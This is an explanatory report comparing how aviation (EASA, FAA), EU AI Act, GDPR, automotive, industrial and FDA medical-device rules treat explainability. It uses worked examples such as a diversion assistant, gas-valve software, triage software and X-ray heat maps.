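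Under EXP-04, the system should be able to indicate the confidence level of an output, based on measurements or a calculation of uncertainty. EXP-05 to EXP-07 add monitors for the inputs, the outputs and the confidence level. These resemble NIST's principle of knowledge limits. A pilot who sees a reading of 60 per cent knows to be careful with the ranking, but does not learn the reason for it.

A confidence level is useful only if it matches performance. If the assistant reports 90 per cent confidence on each of 200 test flights and experts agree with its first choice on 180 of them, the figure is accurate. If they agree on only 140, the true rate is 70 per cent, but a monitor that raises an alert when reported confidence falls below 80 per cent will not raise one on any of the flights. The monitoring under EXP-07 therefore depends on the accuracy of the confidence level from EXP-04.

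EASA asks for monitoring of both the range and the distribution of inputs. For example, a model might be trained on flights with crosswinds of up to 35 knots, 95 per cent of them with less than 20 knots. A flight with a 33-knot crosswind would be within range, but the model would have been trained on few flights with such strong winds. A winter in which a third of diversions had crosswinds above 20 knots would differ greatly from the training data. A range check on each flight would miss this change, but a comparison over many flights could reveal it.

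EXP-08 and EXP-09 cover recording. Airlines need the data to monitor how crews use the system, and the applicant needs the data to find problems in service, such as a gradual change in the inputs. Investigators need enough data to reconstruct the exact sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. They also need to identify when communication between the crew and the system broke down, which may require voice or image recordings. For an airborne system, EASA expects a memory that survives a crash. The recorder can be separate from the AI system.

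Recorded inputs and outputs show what the network did but not why. But because EASA requires the model to be frozen at approval, investigators who have the flight's data and the exact version of the network can rerun it with a worse forecast for airport A and see whether A still ranks first. They could do the same for every other input. This might let them explain the assistant's ranking several weeks later, even if it gave the crew no reasons.

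### The diversion assistant under the pilot's objectives

In the example where a passenger has a heart attack during a flight, the version of the assistant that uses a weighted formula scores airport A 4 points higher than airport B.

The applicant first decides, under EXP-10, which outputs need explaining. The ranking needs reasons, while a runway length from a database probably needs only its source. EASA applies EXP-10 to each output relevant to the user's task, so an applicant who forgot the warning about out-of-date forecasts would also omit it from the later work.

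Under EXP-11, explanations should be clear. "Weather +5" could mean five points or five knots, and the pilot might not know whether the comparison is with airport B or with an average airport. "A leads B by 5 points on weather" removes the ambiguity. Under EASA's suggested means of compliance, the user should also perceive the explanation correctly, understand it in the context of the task and be able to act on it. Designers can correct the wording themselves, but they need pilots to find out whether an explanation meets these other criteria.

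EXP-12 requires relevance, which EASA defines by use. An explanation is relevant if the person who receives it can use it to judge whether the decision is appropriate. EASA suggests six kinds of information that it could contain, which for this flight might be:

- the goal, which is to get the passenger to medical care quickly and safely;
- the background to the system's training, for instance that few of the example flights took place in winter;
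- the usual way of reasoning, here the weights of 0.5 for weather, 0.3 for closeness and 0.2 for medical care;
- the context that the assistant considered, such as the fog forecast at B and the hospital near A;
- the trade-off it made, in which A's better weather and hospital outweigh the longer flight;
- the source and time of each forecast, so that both pilots work from the same data.

The weights may surprise this pilot, who selected the medical mode but sees that medical care counts for only a fifth of the score. That gives the pilot a reason to question the ranking, which is a good outcome for an explanation even if it lowers confidence in the assistant.

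All six would be too much for a small display during an emergency. Under EXP-13, the applicant should choose the level of detail according to the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and general trust in the system. With ten minutes left to decide, one line might be enough: "A is further, but has better weather and a cardiac hospital." EXP-14 says that users should be able to customise the detail if the system offers that option, for example by choosing a setting before departure. EASA also allows the system to adapt the detail to the situation within limits the designer has set.

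Trust is an awkward factor in EXP-13. EASA reasons that users who trust a system may accept less detail, while those with low trust may ask for more. A designer who followed this closely would give the least information to pilots who trust the assistant too much, even though they most need a reason to check it. EASA also warns, in its 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, that people may over-trust a system's outputs. Expertise and time pressure are better grounds than trust for shortening an explanation.

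EXP-15 concerns the timing of explanations. At Level 1B the pilot decides, so the system has to give its main reasons before the pilot commits to an airport. EASA gives a more demanding example for systems that act by themselves. A system that can lower the landing gear should inform the crew before doing so, because the change affects how the aircraft flies and could startle them. EXP-16 adds explanations on request. The pilot might tap airport B to see why it came second, and the captain might look at the full table once the aircraft has turned towards A.

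EASA also says that in a time-critical situation the user neither needs nor benefits from a real-time explanation. This is sensible for a system that has already acted to prevent an immediate danger, but harder to apply to the diversion assistant. A crew with smoke in the cabin has little time to read but still has to accept or reject the proposed airport, so it must judge the ranking from what it already knows.

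### Explanations that pilots work out for themselves

EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for the knowledge of how a system works that users gain in training. In flight, they use that knowledge to interpret the system's decisions, in EASA's words, "on behalf of the AI-based system". The airline could also tell them before the flight about any changes it has made to suit its own operations. EASA introduces latent explainability in its suggested means of compliance for EXP-15 and EXP-16, as the form of explainability available before operation.

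A pilot who has learned the three weights can see from the forecasts and the map why A might be better than B, without opening the table. The system provides no explanation during the flight. Under Köhl and colleagues' definition, the means of explanation is the training course, completed before the flight, together with the pilot's memory. Latent explainability is therefore close to pure capability, and it suits emergencies because it adds nothing to the display.

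Pilot training also has weaknesses that an explanation on the display does not. The display can calculate how much each factor contributes on the current flight, but a trained pilot has to estimate this and may get it wrong. If the developer retrains the network, the display can use the new model at once, while the pilot keeps applying the old lesson until the next course. Pilots may also learn little from a course on a network beyond its tendencies.

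The assessor also has a problem, because EXP-17 requires "the specified explanation" to be valid, which suggests one that the applicant has defined in advance. A reason that a pilot works out under pressure is not specified in advance, and the pilot may never say it aloud. The assessor can check the course material for errors, and a prediction test with trained pilots would measure latent explainability better than attendance records.

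EXP-18, which also concerns training, has the applicant provide procedures for responding when the monitors detect unfamiliar conditions or low confidence. For example, the pilot might learn to ignore the ranking and use the conventional diversion procedure when an amber warning appears. Under EXP-19, information about unsafe operating conditions must reach the user early enough for corrective action. A pilot can follow these procedures and act on this information without knowing how the network ranks airports.

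### What counts as a valid explanation

Under EXP-17, which is one sentence long, the applicant should ensure that the specified explanation is valid for each output relevant to the user's task. EASA lists validity among the attributes that make operational explainability measurable, along with understandability, relevance, level of abstraction and timeliness. EASA gives a paragraph or more on how an applicant might satisfy each of the other four, but suggests no means of compliance for validity.

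Several other objectives lack one too, including EXP-01 and EXP-10. An applicant can probably manage without help there, since drawing up a list of audiences or outputs is a familiar task. With EXP-17, the applicant first has to decide what "valid" means, and the sentence allows at least three readings:

- The explanation is valid if its statements are true. Airport A does have a clear forecast and a cardiac hospital.
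- It is valid if its reasons are good enough to support the decision, as they are here.
- It is valid if it gives the reasons that actually produced the ranking.

The network with the unrelated language model passes EXP-17 under the first two readings and fails under the third. It could also pass most of the other objectives for users, because its sentence is clear (EXP-11), brief (EXP-13), on time (EXP-15) and available on request (EXP-16). It arguably passes EXP-12 too, because a pilot can use the forecast and the hospital to judge whether A is appropriate. EASA suggests, but does not require, that an explanation describe the system's reasoning. The third reading of EXP-17 is therefore the clearest basis in these objectives for excluding an assistant whose explanations are unrelated to its decisions.

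Two points support the third reading, which makes validity close to faithfulness. EASA wants operational explanations to help users anticipate the system's behaviour, and a justification unrelated to how the system produced its output cannot do that. The definition of explainability also refers to reliable information on how the system produces its results. One could still defend the looser readings on the ground that the pilot's task is to choose a safe airport, for which true, sufficient reasons are enough.

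With the weighted formula, an applicant could satisfy this reading by conventional means. The display takes its figures from the same calculation as the ranking, and the applicant can confirm this with the usual trace from requirements to code and tests. A gains 5 points for weather and 8 for medical care and loses 9 for closeness, which gives its 4-point lead. A test can check this kind of sum on any flight.

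With a neural network, the applicant would probably use one of the methods documented under EXP-03, which EASA also allows for operational explanations. Any inaccuracy in the method would then reach the pilot's display. A means of compliance would have to state how closely the explanation must match the network's computation, how to measure the match, and under what conditions the applicant must demonstrate it. It would also have to specify whether "each output" refers to a type of output, such as the ranking, or to every ranking on every flight, which the applicant could not prove from a sample of flights.

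### From guidance to rules

When EASA published the second issue, it expected to fill in missing means of compliance from research, discussions in certification projects and industry standards. It named in particular the research project MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), which it describes as having dealt with how well models generalise to new data, whether the data are complete and representative, and how robust the algorithms and models are. These are questions of learning assurance, so progress on them would make the assistant's ranking more dependable but would not show whether its explanations are valid.

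Two later EASA texts could have supplied a means of compliance for EXP-17. Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025, proposes "detailed specifications" on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU AI Act, which applies to aviation through amendments to aviation law. Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026. EASA's published summaries of the two texts mention no means of compliance for EXP-17, but they are short and do not go through individual objectives, so the full texts may still contain one.

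The summaries show that EASA's proposal still classifies systems by how much authority they have and adjusts the requirements to the safety impact. Halldale also lists explainability among the elements of the framework. According to AVweb, the proposal sets general standards for assistants (Level 1 in the concept paper) and for systems that share tasks with people (Level 2). The standards cover ethics and human factors as well as AI assurance.

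EASA has also moved a question about people's interaction with AI from the ethics objectives to explainability, and over-reliance to human factors, according to Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. This puts over-reliance closer to the objectives for explanations, and explanations that are persuasive but wrong can cause over-reliance.

In its 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA describes explainability more broadly. It groups explainability with transparency and refers to the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's "intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs". A good manual could provide most of that without explaining how the network arrives at a ranking. The paper is a summary for other regulators and does not replace the 2024 definition, but an applicant who relied on it alone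 could easily miss the demand for information about how the system produces its results.

The paper also suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants. One is how they have addressed "alerts, explanations, override and training", but none is about whether the explanations are correct.

Proposed Issue 3 (EASA, 2026) mainly extends the existing guidance. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It also explores Level 3, including operations with no user present. Each addition changes what there is to explain. A symbolic system may be able to list the rules behind a conclusion, but a list of several hundred would not help a pilot. In reinforcement learning, the reason for an action can lie in rewards expected many steps later. The consultation on the draft closed on 12 August 2026.

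None of this is binding yet. Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026, and EASA has yet to respond to them. AVweb reports that a second proposal will connect the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list the affected regulations, which include those on aircrew, controllers' licences, air traffic management, drone airspace and aerodromes. According to Waller, this phase of the work runs from 2024 to 2027. For now, a company developing the diversion assistant would have to agree with EASA, within its own certification project, on how to show that the assistant's explanations are valid.

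### The FAA and the industry standard

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and planned work, but has no numbered objectives for explanations like EASA's EXP-10 to EXP-17. It separates learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which continues to change in service. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. EASA's limits on criticality and its requirement for frozen models have a similar effect.

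The two agencies differ more in how they describe the system's role. One of the FAA's principles is to avoid personifying AI and to treat it as a tool for which people remain responsible. EASA shares this concern to some extent, and uses the term "situation representation" to avoid implying that a system is aware. But it also expects AI systems to become "teammates", and at Level 2B it wants explanations that help a pilot negotiate with the system. An applicant following the FAA's principle would have reason to present a display of the same explanations simply as information from a tool.

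Both authorities look to industry for a common standard. A joint committee of SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe is writing one, which will be numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324. It is a process standard for developing and approving aviation products that contain machine learning, so its role resembles that of DO-178C for conventional software. In June 2026, Zietsman described ED-324 as still in development, with a target date of December 2026. EASA said it would use the committee's work, among other sources, to complete its means of compliance, so the standard could eventually help with EXP-17.

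Zietsman criticises ED-324 and NPA 2025-07 for having no criterion for when the document that governs an AI system is complete. The explainability objectives have the same problem. EXP-17 covers only the outputs that the applicant has identified as relevant to the user's task, so even with an agreed test of validity, the pilot could receive an unchecked explanation for an output that the applicant left off the list.

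## The EU AI Act: interpretable systems and the right to an explanation

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for AI in many industries, and EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal in response to them. The Act places most duties on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Providers have to make high-risk systems understandable to deployers and document them for the authorities. Only Article 86 gives people affected by a decision a right to an explanation.

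Suppose a gas company's control room uses a software company's neural network to predict dangerous rises in pressure and recommend which valves to close. The operator on duty decides whether to close them. The software company is the provider and the gas company is the deployer.

### Which products the Act reaches

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including safety components in the supply of gas, water and electricity, so it covers the gas company's software. Annex I lists EU product laws. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an independent assessment of the product.

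The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and pressure equipment, alongside the product law. Very little of the Act applies to products in Section B, such as cars and trains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the digital omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and leaves Section B products subject mainly to the rule that classifies them, an article on real-world testing and the Act's final articles.

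Several of those final articles amend the sectors' own laws. Articles 102 to 108 cover railways, marine equipment and civil aviation, among others, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. Article 109 covers vehicle safety. Under Article 108, the Commission must take the Act's technical requirements, including Articles 11 to 14, "into account" when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. The omnibus adds the same clause to seven more articles of the main aviation regulation. It also confirms that the Commission should consider the sector's particular features and not interfere with its existing assessment procedures.

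The company that makes the diversion assistant therefore has to meet whatever version of Article 13 the aviation rules contain, not Article 13 itself. Annex I lists the aviation regulation only as far as it concerns unmanned aircraft, so an assistant in an airliner is not high-risk under that annex. Article 108 can still apply to the assistant, because it covers any AI system that counts as a safety component.

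The omnibus clarified that software is a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, but not if it only provides user assistance or convenience unrelated to safety. The diversion assistant might propose a runway too short for a damaged aircraft, so a developer would have a weak argument for calling it user assistance on the grounds that the pilot makes the decision.

The omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, on stricter terms than aviation. The Commission must add requirements to the machinery regulation that reflect the Act's own and give a consistent level of protection. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Article 108, which covers aviation, requires no such level of protection and sets no deadline.

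| AI system | Articles 11 to 14 | Date | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety component in a gas, water or electricity network (Annex III) | Apply directly | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Emergency patient triage (Annex III) | Apply directly | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Safety component of a medical device or lift (Annex I, Section A) | Apply directly, unless the Commission limits them | 2 August 2028 | Only if Annex III also lists the use |
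| Safety component of machinery (Section B) | Through additions to the machinery regulation | By 2 August 2028 | No |
| Safety component of an aircraft, car or train (Section B) | Through the sector's own rules | None fixed | No |

The limits for Section A are also new. Where a product law already gives equal or better protection, the Commission can restrict the Act's requirements, including Article 13. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this covers. Medical devices have their own rules on information for users, so a manufacturer may not know until then how much of Article 13 it has to meet.

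### The dates after the omnibus

The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems covered by Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those covered by Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

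If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A lift controller first sold in July 2028, for example, could stay on the market for years without the transparency that Article 13 requires. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

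The omnibus did not postpone Article 86. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the general application date is unchanged for provisions without their own date. Article 86 has none, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems in Annex III, and the rules that classify them do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for existing products also covers deployers. A person who asked for an explanation today would probably struggle to enforce the right.

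### What deployers must be able to understand

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 13 requires providers to make the operation of a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Besides this requirement on the system itself, the article requires instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. "Where applicable", the instructions must describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

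The Act defines neither "interpret" nor "explain". Suppose the gas company's software displays "valve 7: 0.8". In a weak sense, the operator can interpret this once they know that 0.8 is the probability that pressure will pass the safe limit within ten minutes. In a stronger sense, the operator must also know why the figure is so high, perhaps because flow has risen at one pumping station. A good manual can provide the first kind of understanding for any well-tested neural network, but the second is possible only if someone can work out why the network produced its output.

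Article 14 concerns the people who supervise the system while it runs. The provider must enable them, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article gives available "interpretation tools and methods" as an example of what can help them interpret the output, and these could include a display of Shapley values.

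The provider can build such measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. aai-institute's *Human Oversight*, a guide for engineers, likewise says that people can learn to understand outputs through built-in features or through the instructions. A gas company could therefore train its operators and give them a procedure for checking each recommendation against the pressure sensors. This resembles EASA's latent explainability and has the same weakness, which is that operators can learn only what somebody knows about the network.

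Neither article directly requires the explanations that a system gives during use to be faithful. A language model with no access to the network's calculation could still generate the explanation "flow is rising at station 4" for the operator. The requirement for correct instructions offers some protection, because an accurate description of the feature would have to disclose that the text does not come from the network's calculation. An assessor could also argue that an operator who receives such text cannot interpret the output correctly, but this argument works only if Article 14 uses "interpret" in the stronger sense.

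### Documents and logs

Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation that lets authorities and independent assessors judge whether the system complies. Annex IV lists the contents, as applicable to each system. They include the general logic of the system and its algorithms, what developers designed it to optimise, "the relevance of the different parameters", and the key design choices and the reasons for them. The provider must also assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the outputs, and include dated and signed test reports.

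"Rationale" here means the developers' reasons for a design, whereas the ISO/IEC specification uses it for the causes of a system's decision. The software company could explain why it trained the network to miss as few pressure rises as possible and why it accepted more false alarms in return. That explanation would meet McDermid and colleagues' demand for reasons that justify a model, but an assessor could not learn from it why the network recommended closing valve 7 last Tuesday.

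Annex IV also fits neural networks awkwardly. A provider can state the relevance of each weight in a formula with three weights. No provider could do this usefully for millions of weights, and an assessor would probably accept a description of the main inputs and training settings instead. The documentation can therefore be complete for a model that nobody understands in detail. For products in Section A, Article 11 lets the provider combine this documentation with the documents that the product law requires.

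Article 12 requires systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. RGPD's *Article 12* reproduces the three purposes of these records: identifying risks and substantial modifications, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and helping the deployer monitor operation. They do not include explaining individual outputs. EASA's recording objectives also serve accident investigators. A gas company that wants to rerun the network after an explosion should check that its logs contain the sensor readings and the model's version, as well as the alarms.

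### Whether Article 13 requires explainable models

On one reading of Article 13, a provider may sell a high-risk system only if deployers can find out why it produces its outputs. On the other, a provider may sell an opaque model if it documents the model well enough for deployers to use it properly. The difference matters most for large neural networks, which could meet the second requirement but not the first.

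The wording of Article 13(1) supports the demand for explainable models. It requires transparency in how a provider designs and develops the system, and Article 13(2) separately requires instructions. If instructions alone were enough, the first paragraph would add little. Recital 72, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, presents the rule as a response to the opacity and complexity of some AI systems and says that providers should design systems so that deployers can "understand how the AI system works". Recital 27 links transparency to "appropriate traceability and explainability". The omnibus also names lack of transparency among the AI-specific risks that the Act addresses, and instructions do not make a model less opaque.

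Article 13 can be read as requiring documentation rather than explainable systems. It requires the instructions for use to describe a system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", a qualification that would be pointless if every high-risk system had to have that ability. It also requires only an appropriate type and degree of transparency, judged by whether providers and deployers can meet their other obligations. Recitals help to interpret the articles but cannot create duties of their own.

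The Act's history also favours this reading. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that providers use all available technical means, in line with the state of the art, to make outputs interpretable, but the final Act does not contain that sentence. The omnibus added a list of the kinds of high-risk AI that assessment bodies can apply to assess. The list includes image models, generative AI and agentic AI, which acts with some independence. Legislators would hardly have created these categories if they had meant Article 13 to exclude models whose decision process people cannot read directly.

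Guidance for engineers combines the two readings. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* describes instructions for use as the way to make a system's operation transparent. It also lists explainability techniques, both as contributing to this transparency and as a direct source of information for explaining outputs.

The distinction between explainability and explanations resolves part of the dispute. The phrase "where applicable" shows that a high-risk system need not produce explanations, but not that deployers may be left unable to interpret its outputs, since a system can be understandable without producing explanations. For example, a pressure controller that follows a short published formula could satisfy Article 13(1) with no explanation feature. The strongest textual argument for documentation therefore defeats only a demand for explanations and leaves open how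 much deployers must understand.

What the Act requires probably depends on what the deployer has to do with the output. If a gas company's operator can confirm a predicted pressure rise on two independent sensors before acting, it may be enough to know what an output of "0.8" means and how accurate the system has been. If the system recommends closing a valve for reasons that no sensor shows, and closing it would cut off a hospital, the operator can only obey or ignore the recommendation. Appropriate use would then seem to require some access to the reasons. This reading requires more than good documentation but less than a model that is simple throughout. It fits the Act's phrase "type and degree" best, though no court has yet confirmed it.

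### The draft standards

Harmonised standards, which are European standards requested by the Commission, could settle much of this in practice. Once the Commission has published a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing a three-part standard, EN 18229, on logging, transparency and human oversight.

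The logging part defines what counts as an event, gives general principles for logging, and sets requirements for identifying which events to record. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) warns that it is a draft for comment and may change. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the draft had reached public enquiry and that a related international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft.

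StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a draft on transparency with terminology, requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market in any sector. Its entry for the third part, on human oversight, gives the same scope. Neither description mentions a test of explanations, though both are only a couple of sentences long. The public could comment on the oversight draft until 7 October 2026, according to the German standards body's entry, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Because the drafts apply to every sector, they may well let each provider decide how much its deployers need to understand.

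Without finished standards, providers have to describe their own solutions in the technical documentation. Some manufacturers also lose the cheaper option of assessing their own products, which certain product laws allow if the manufacturer applies harmonised standards. For a product in Section A that contains high-risk AI, the omnibus allows self-assessment only if harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, cover all of the Act's technical requirements. If they covered everything except transparency, the manufacturer would still need an outside assessor.

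### A person's right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The right applies only when the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, and the person considers the impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights adverse. The deployer must then explain, in a "clear and meaningful" way, what part the AI system played in reaching the decision and what the decision's main elements were.

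Few safety-critical systems fall under Article 86. It excludes critical infrastructure (point 2 of Annex III), so a household that loses its heating because the gas company followed an AI system's advice has no right under the article to learn why. A passenger on a diverted flight has no such right either, because Annex III does not list diversion assistants. The clearest safety-critical use still covered is emergency triage, where software helps staff decide which patients to treat first.

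Suppose triage software rates a patient with chest pain as low priority, a nurse agrees, and the patient's condition worsens during a three-hour wait. The hospital could explain that the software proposed a category and the nurse reviewed it, and that the main grounds were a normal heart rate and the patient's age. These are elements of the hospital's decision, and the nurse may know them without knowing how the software reached its rating. But if the nurse simply accepted the rating, the hospital has no grounds of its own to report, and it can give a meaningful answer only if it can find out why the software produced that rating.

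The provider may not have made the information needed for an explanation available. Article 13 requires enough transparency to meet the obligations in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the right to an explanation is in Article 86, which belongs to a different chapter. A hospital could therefore owe a patient an explanation that the software company had no clear duty to make possible. The hospital would do well to include that duty in the purchase contract.

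### The ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. AlgoSoc points out that this other law is mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people subject to a decision based solely on automated processing ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice ruled on the meaning of that phrase on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

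A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer not creditworthy enough. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing rights.

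The phrase "actually applied" excludes a justification that had no influence on the result. Neither Article 13 nor Article 86 is as explicit, and EASA's objective that explanations be "valid" can be read more loosely. A customer refused a phone contract therefore has a clearer claim to an explanation of what influenced the result than the operator of a gas network or a pilot choosing an airport.

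The ruling does not require a simple model. A company can rerun an opaque model with a higher income and truthfully report that the customer would then have passed. This counterfactual describes the model's behaviour, even if nobody can say how the weights produce it. It may be incomplete, since a change of address might have had the same effect and the company may not have tried it.

The GDPR rarely applies to the systems that keep machines safe. The gas company's network processes pressure readings, which are not normally personal data. In the triage case, the software does process the patient's data, but the rule on solely automated processing does not apply if a nurse really reviews the rating. The patient then has to rely on Article 86 and could receive an accurate account of the nurse's reasons that does not explain the software's rating.

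## Medical devices, road vehicles and industrial control: how their rules differ

Under the AI Act, a hospital may have to explain a decision it made with the help of software. In the United States, explanations can matter earlier, because they help determine whether software for doctors counts as a medical device. The rules for cars and industrial controllers put more weight on safety arguments, tests and recorded data.

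### Cars and industrial controllers

UN Regulation No. 157 (2020) covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering. To approve such a system, authorities audit the manufacturer's safety work and test the car on a track and on public roads. The car must also carry a recorder that logs certain events, such as the system switching on, prompting the driver to take over or starting an emergency manoeuvre. For some events the recorder also stores a reason from a fixed list, such as a component failure that triggered the prompt to take over.

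Conventional code can supply reasons of this kind. But if the car braked hard because a neural network mistook a shadow for a pedestrian, the recorder would show only the emergency manoeuvre and its time. Investigators would need the camera images and the exact version of the network to find out more.

UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, has the developer write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on AI in road vehicles, also has developers use evidence to argue for safety. An explanation can be part of that evidence. For example, a developer might claim that a network detects pedestrians by their shape rather than by the pavement around them, and support this with heat maps of the pixels that most affected its output. Testing the network on pedestrians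 in car parks and fields would support the same claim even if the heat maps were unreliable.

For industrial control, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards such as IEC 61508. Class II cannot fully meet them, but developers can identify other methods that reduce the risk enough. For Class III, no such methods are known. The report discusses transparency and explainability among the properties that affect risk, but as a technical report it sets no requirements. ISO and IEC planned a successor, TS 22440, to go further.

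A short formula used to control when a relief valve opens would probably belong in Class I, because an assessor can trace it to its requirements. A large network used for the same purpose would need other evidence, such as extensive testing or a conventional controller that can override it. Explainability therefore affects how much of the older method an assessor can reuse.

### How the FDA and its partners define explainability

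The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote a set of principles on transparency with Health Canada and the British medicines regulator, the MHRA. The British version, MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024), dates from 13 June. The American version, FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, defines three related terms:

- **Transparency** is the degree to which a device's relevant audiences receive clear and appropriate information about it, including its intended use, development, performance "and, when available, logic".
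- **Logic** is information about how the device reached an output, or about the basis for a decision or action.
- **Explainability** is the degree to which someone can explain this logic in a way that a person can understand.

Explainability is a capability of the device, while transparency depends on what the company communicates. A company could be open about a network that nobody can explain by publishing where its training images came from, how often it errs in each age group and which scanners reduce its accuracy. If another company kept a simple risk formula secret, its device would be explainable but not transparent.

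The definition of logic, like the ISO/IEC specification, leaves open whether the reasons given must be the ones that produced the device's output. Information about how the device reached an output is a rationale, but "the basis for a decision" could also include a justification.

The principles do not exclude opaque devices. They describe sharing a model's logic as valuable when the information is "available and easily understood", and present all their advice as considerations, not requirements. What is easily understood also depends on the reader. The audiences include patients, carers, health professionals, administrators and the organisations that pay for care, and a hospital physicist may need an account that a patient could not follow.

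Most of the other recommended information concerns the device's limits, including confidence intervals, known biases, failure modes and patient groups that the data represent poorly. FDA and its partners also suggest on-screen warnings that appear at a risky step or when an input has certain features. A warning that the software's data included few scans of children can help a doctor decide how far to trust a result, without explaining how the software reached it.

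### What a company should submit

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what companies should include in applications to sell devices that use AI. The FDA issued it as a draft on 7 January 2025 and has not yet finalised it. In *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, Taylor (2026) reported on 2 October that finalising it was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. Companies will be able to take other approaches even once the recommendations are final.

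Suppose a company wants to sell software that examines chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, gives a probability, and lays a heat map over the image to show which areas mattered. Under the draft, its submission would include the following:

- a description of the device, covering its inputs, outputs and users, and how much of the radiologist's current work it automates;
- the user interface, in pictures or a recorded demonstration, with example reports;
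- labelling that explains what the probability means, where the data came from, how well the software performs in important groups of patients, and what its known limitations are;
- a risk management file, which includes the risks of missing or misunderstood information.

If radiologists can switch off the heat map, the company should describe this setting and how it might affect their decisions. The labelling should also explain any visualisation that adds context to the output, such as the heat map.

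Most of this documentation describes the device in general, so a radiologist could not use it to find out why the software gave one patient a probability of 0.8.

The draft treats poor understanding mainly as a safety risk. The FDA notes that users may not easily understand how a complex algorithm reached its output, and that models may rely on correlations with no plausible biological mechanism. Under the draft, the company should consider the harm that could result and reduce it where necessary. The FDA also warns that disclosing a significant clinical risk may not control it adequately. For example, a warning in the manual that the software often misses collapsed lungs in children does not make it safe for them.

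A company can often get clearance by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The older device need not use AI, as long as the new one has the same intended use and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the older device used a formula that doctors could check by hand and the new one uses an equally accurate neural network, the company would have to argue that losing the formula raises no such questions. That would be difficult if doctors had used the formula to catch errors.

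### Validating a heat map

The draft discusses explanations more directly in an appendix on design. FDA says explainability tools and visualisations can make a model more transparent and increase users' confidence in its output, but could also "significantly mislead users" if the company has not designed and validated them well for the intended group. It therefore says companies should validate them "through appropriate testing".

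This goes further than EASA's one-sentence objective that explanations be valid, because it identifies the danger and calls for a test. However, the word "appropriate" leaves the choice of test open. Elsewhere, the draft uses the legal definition of validation, which is objective evidence that a product can consistently meet the requirements for a specific intended use. A company must therefore decide what its heat map is for before validating it.

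If the purpose is to direct the radiologist's attention to the collapsed part of the lung, the company could measure how well the heat maps match experts' outlines of that part on several hundred X-rays. If the purpose is to show what the network relied on, the company could cover the highlighted area and check whether the probability falls.

A heat map can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs in the training data would show one. A network might learn to look for the drain, and would then miss untreated patients, who need the software most. A faithful map would match the experts' outlines badly because it would highlight the drain, while a map that always highlighted the lung would match them well and hide the fault. The company should run both tests, and investigate the network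 as well as the map if the results disagree.

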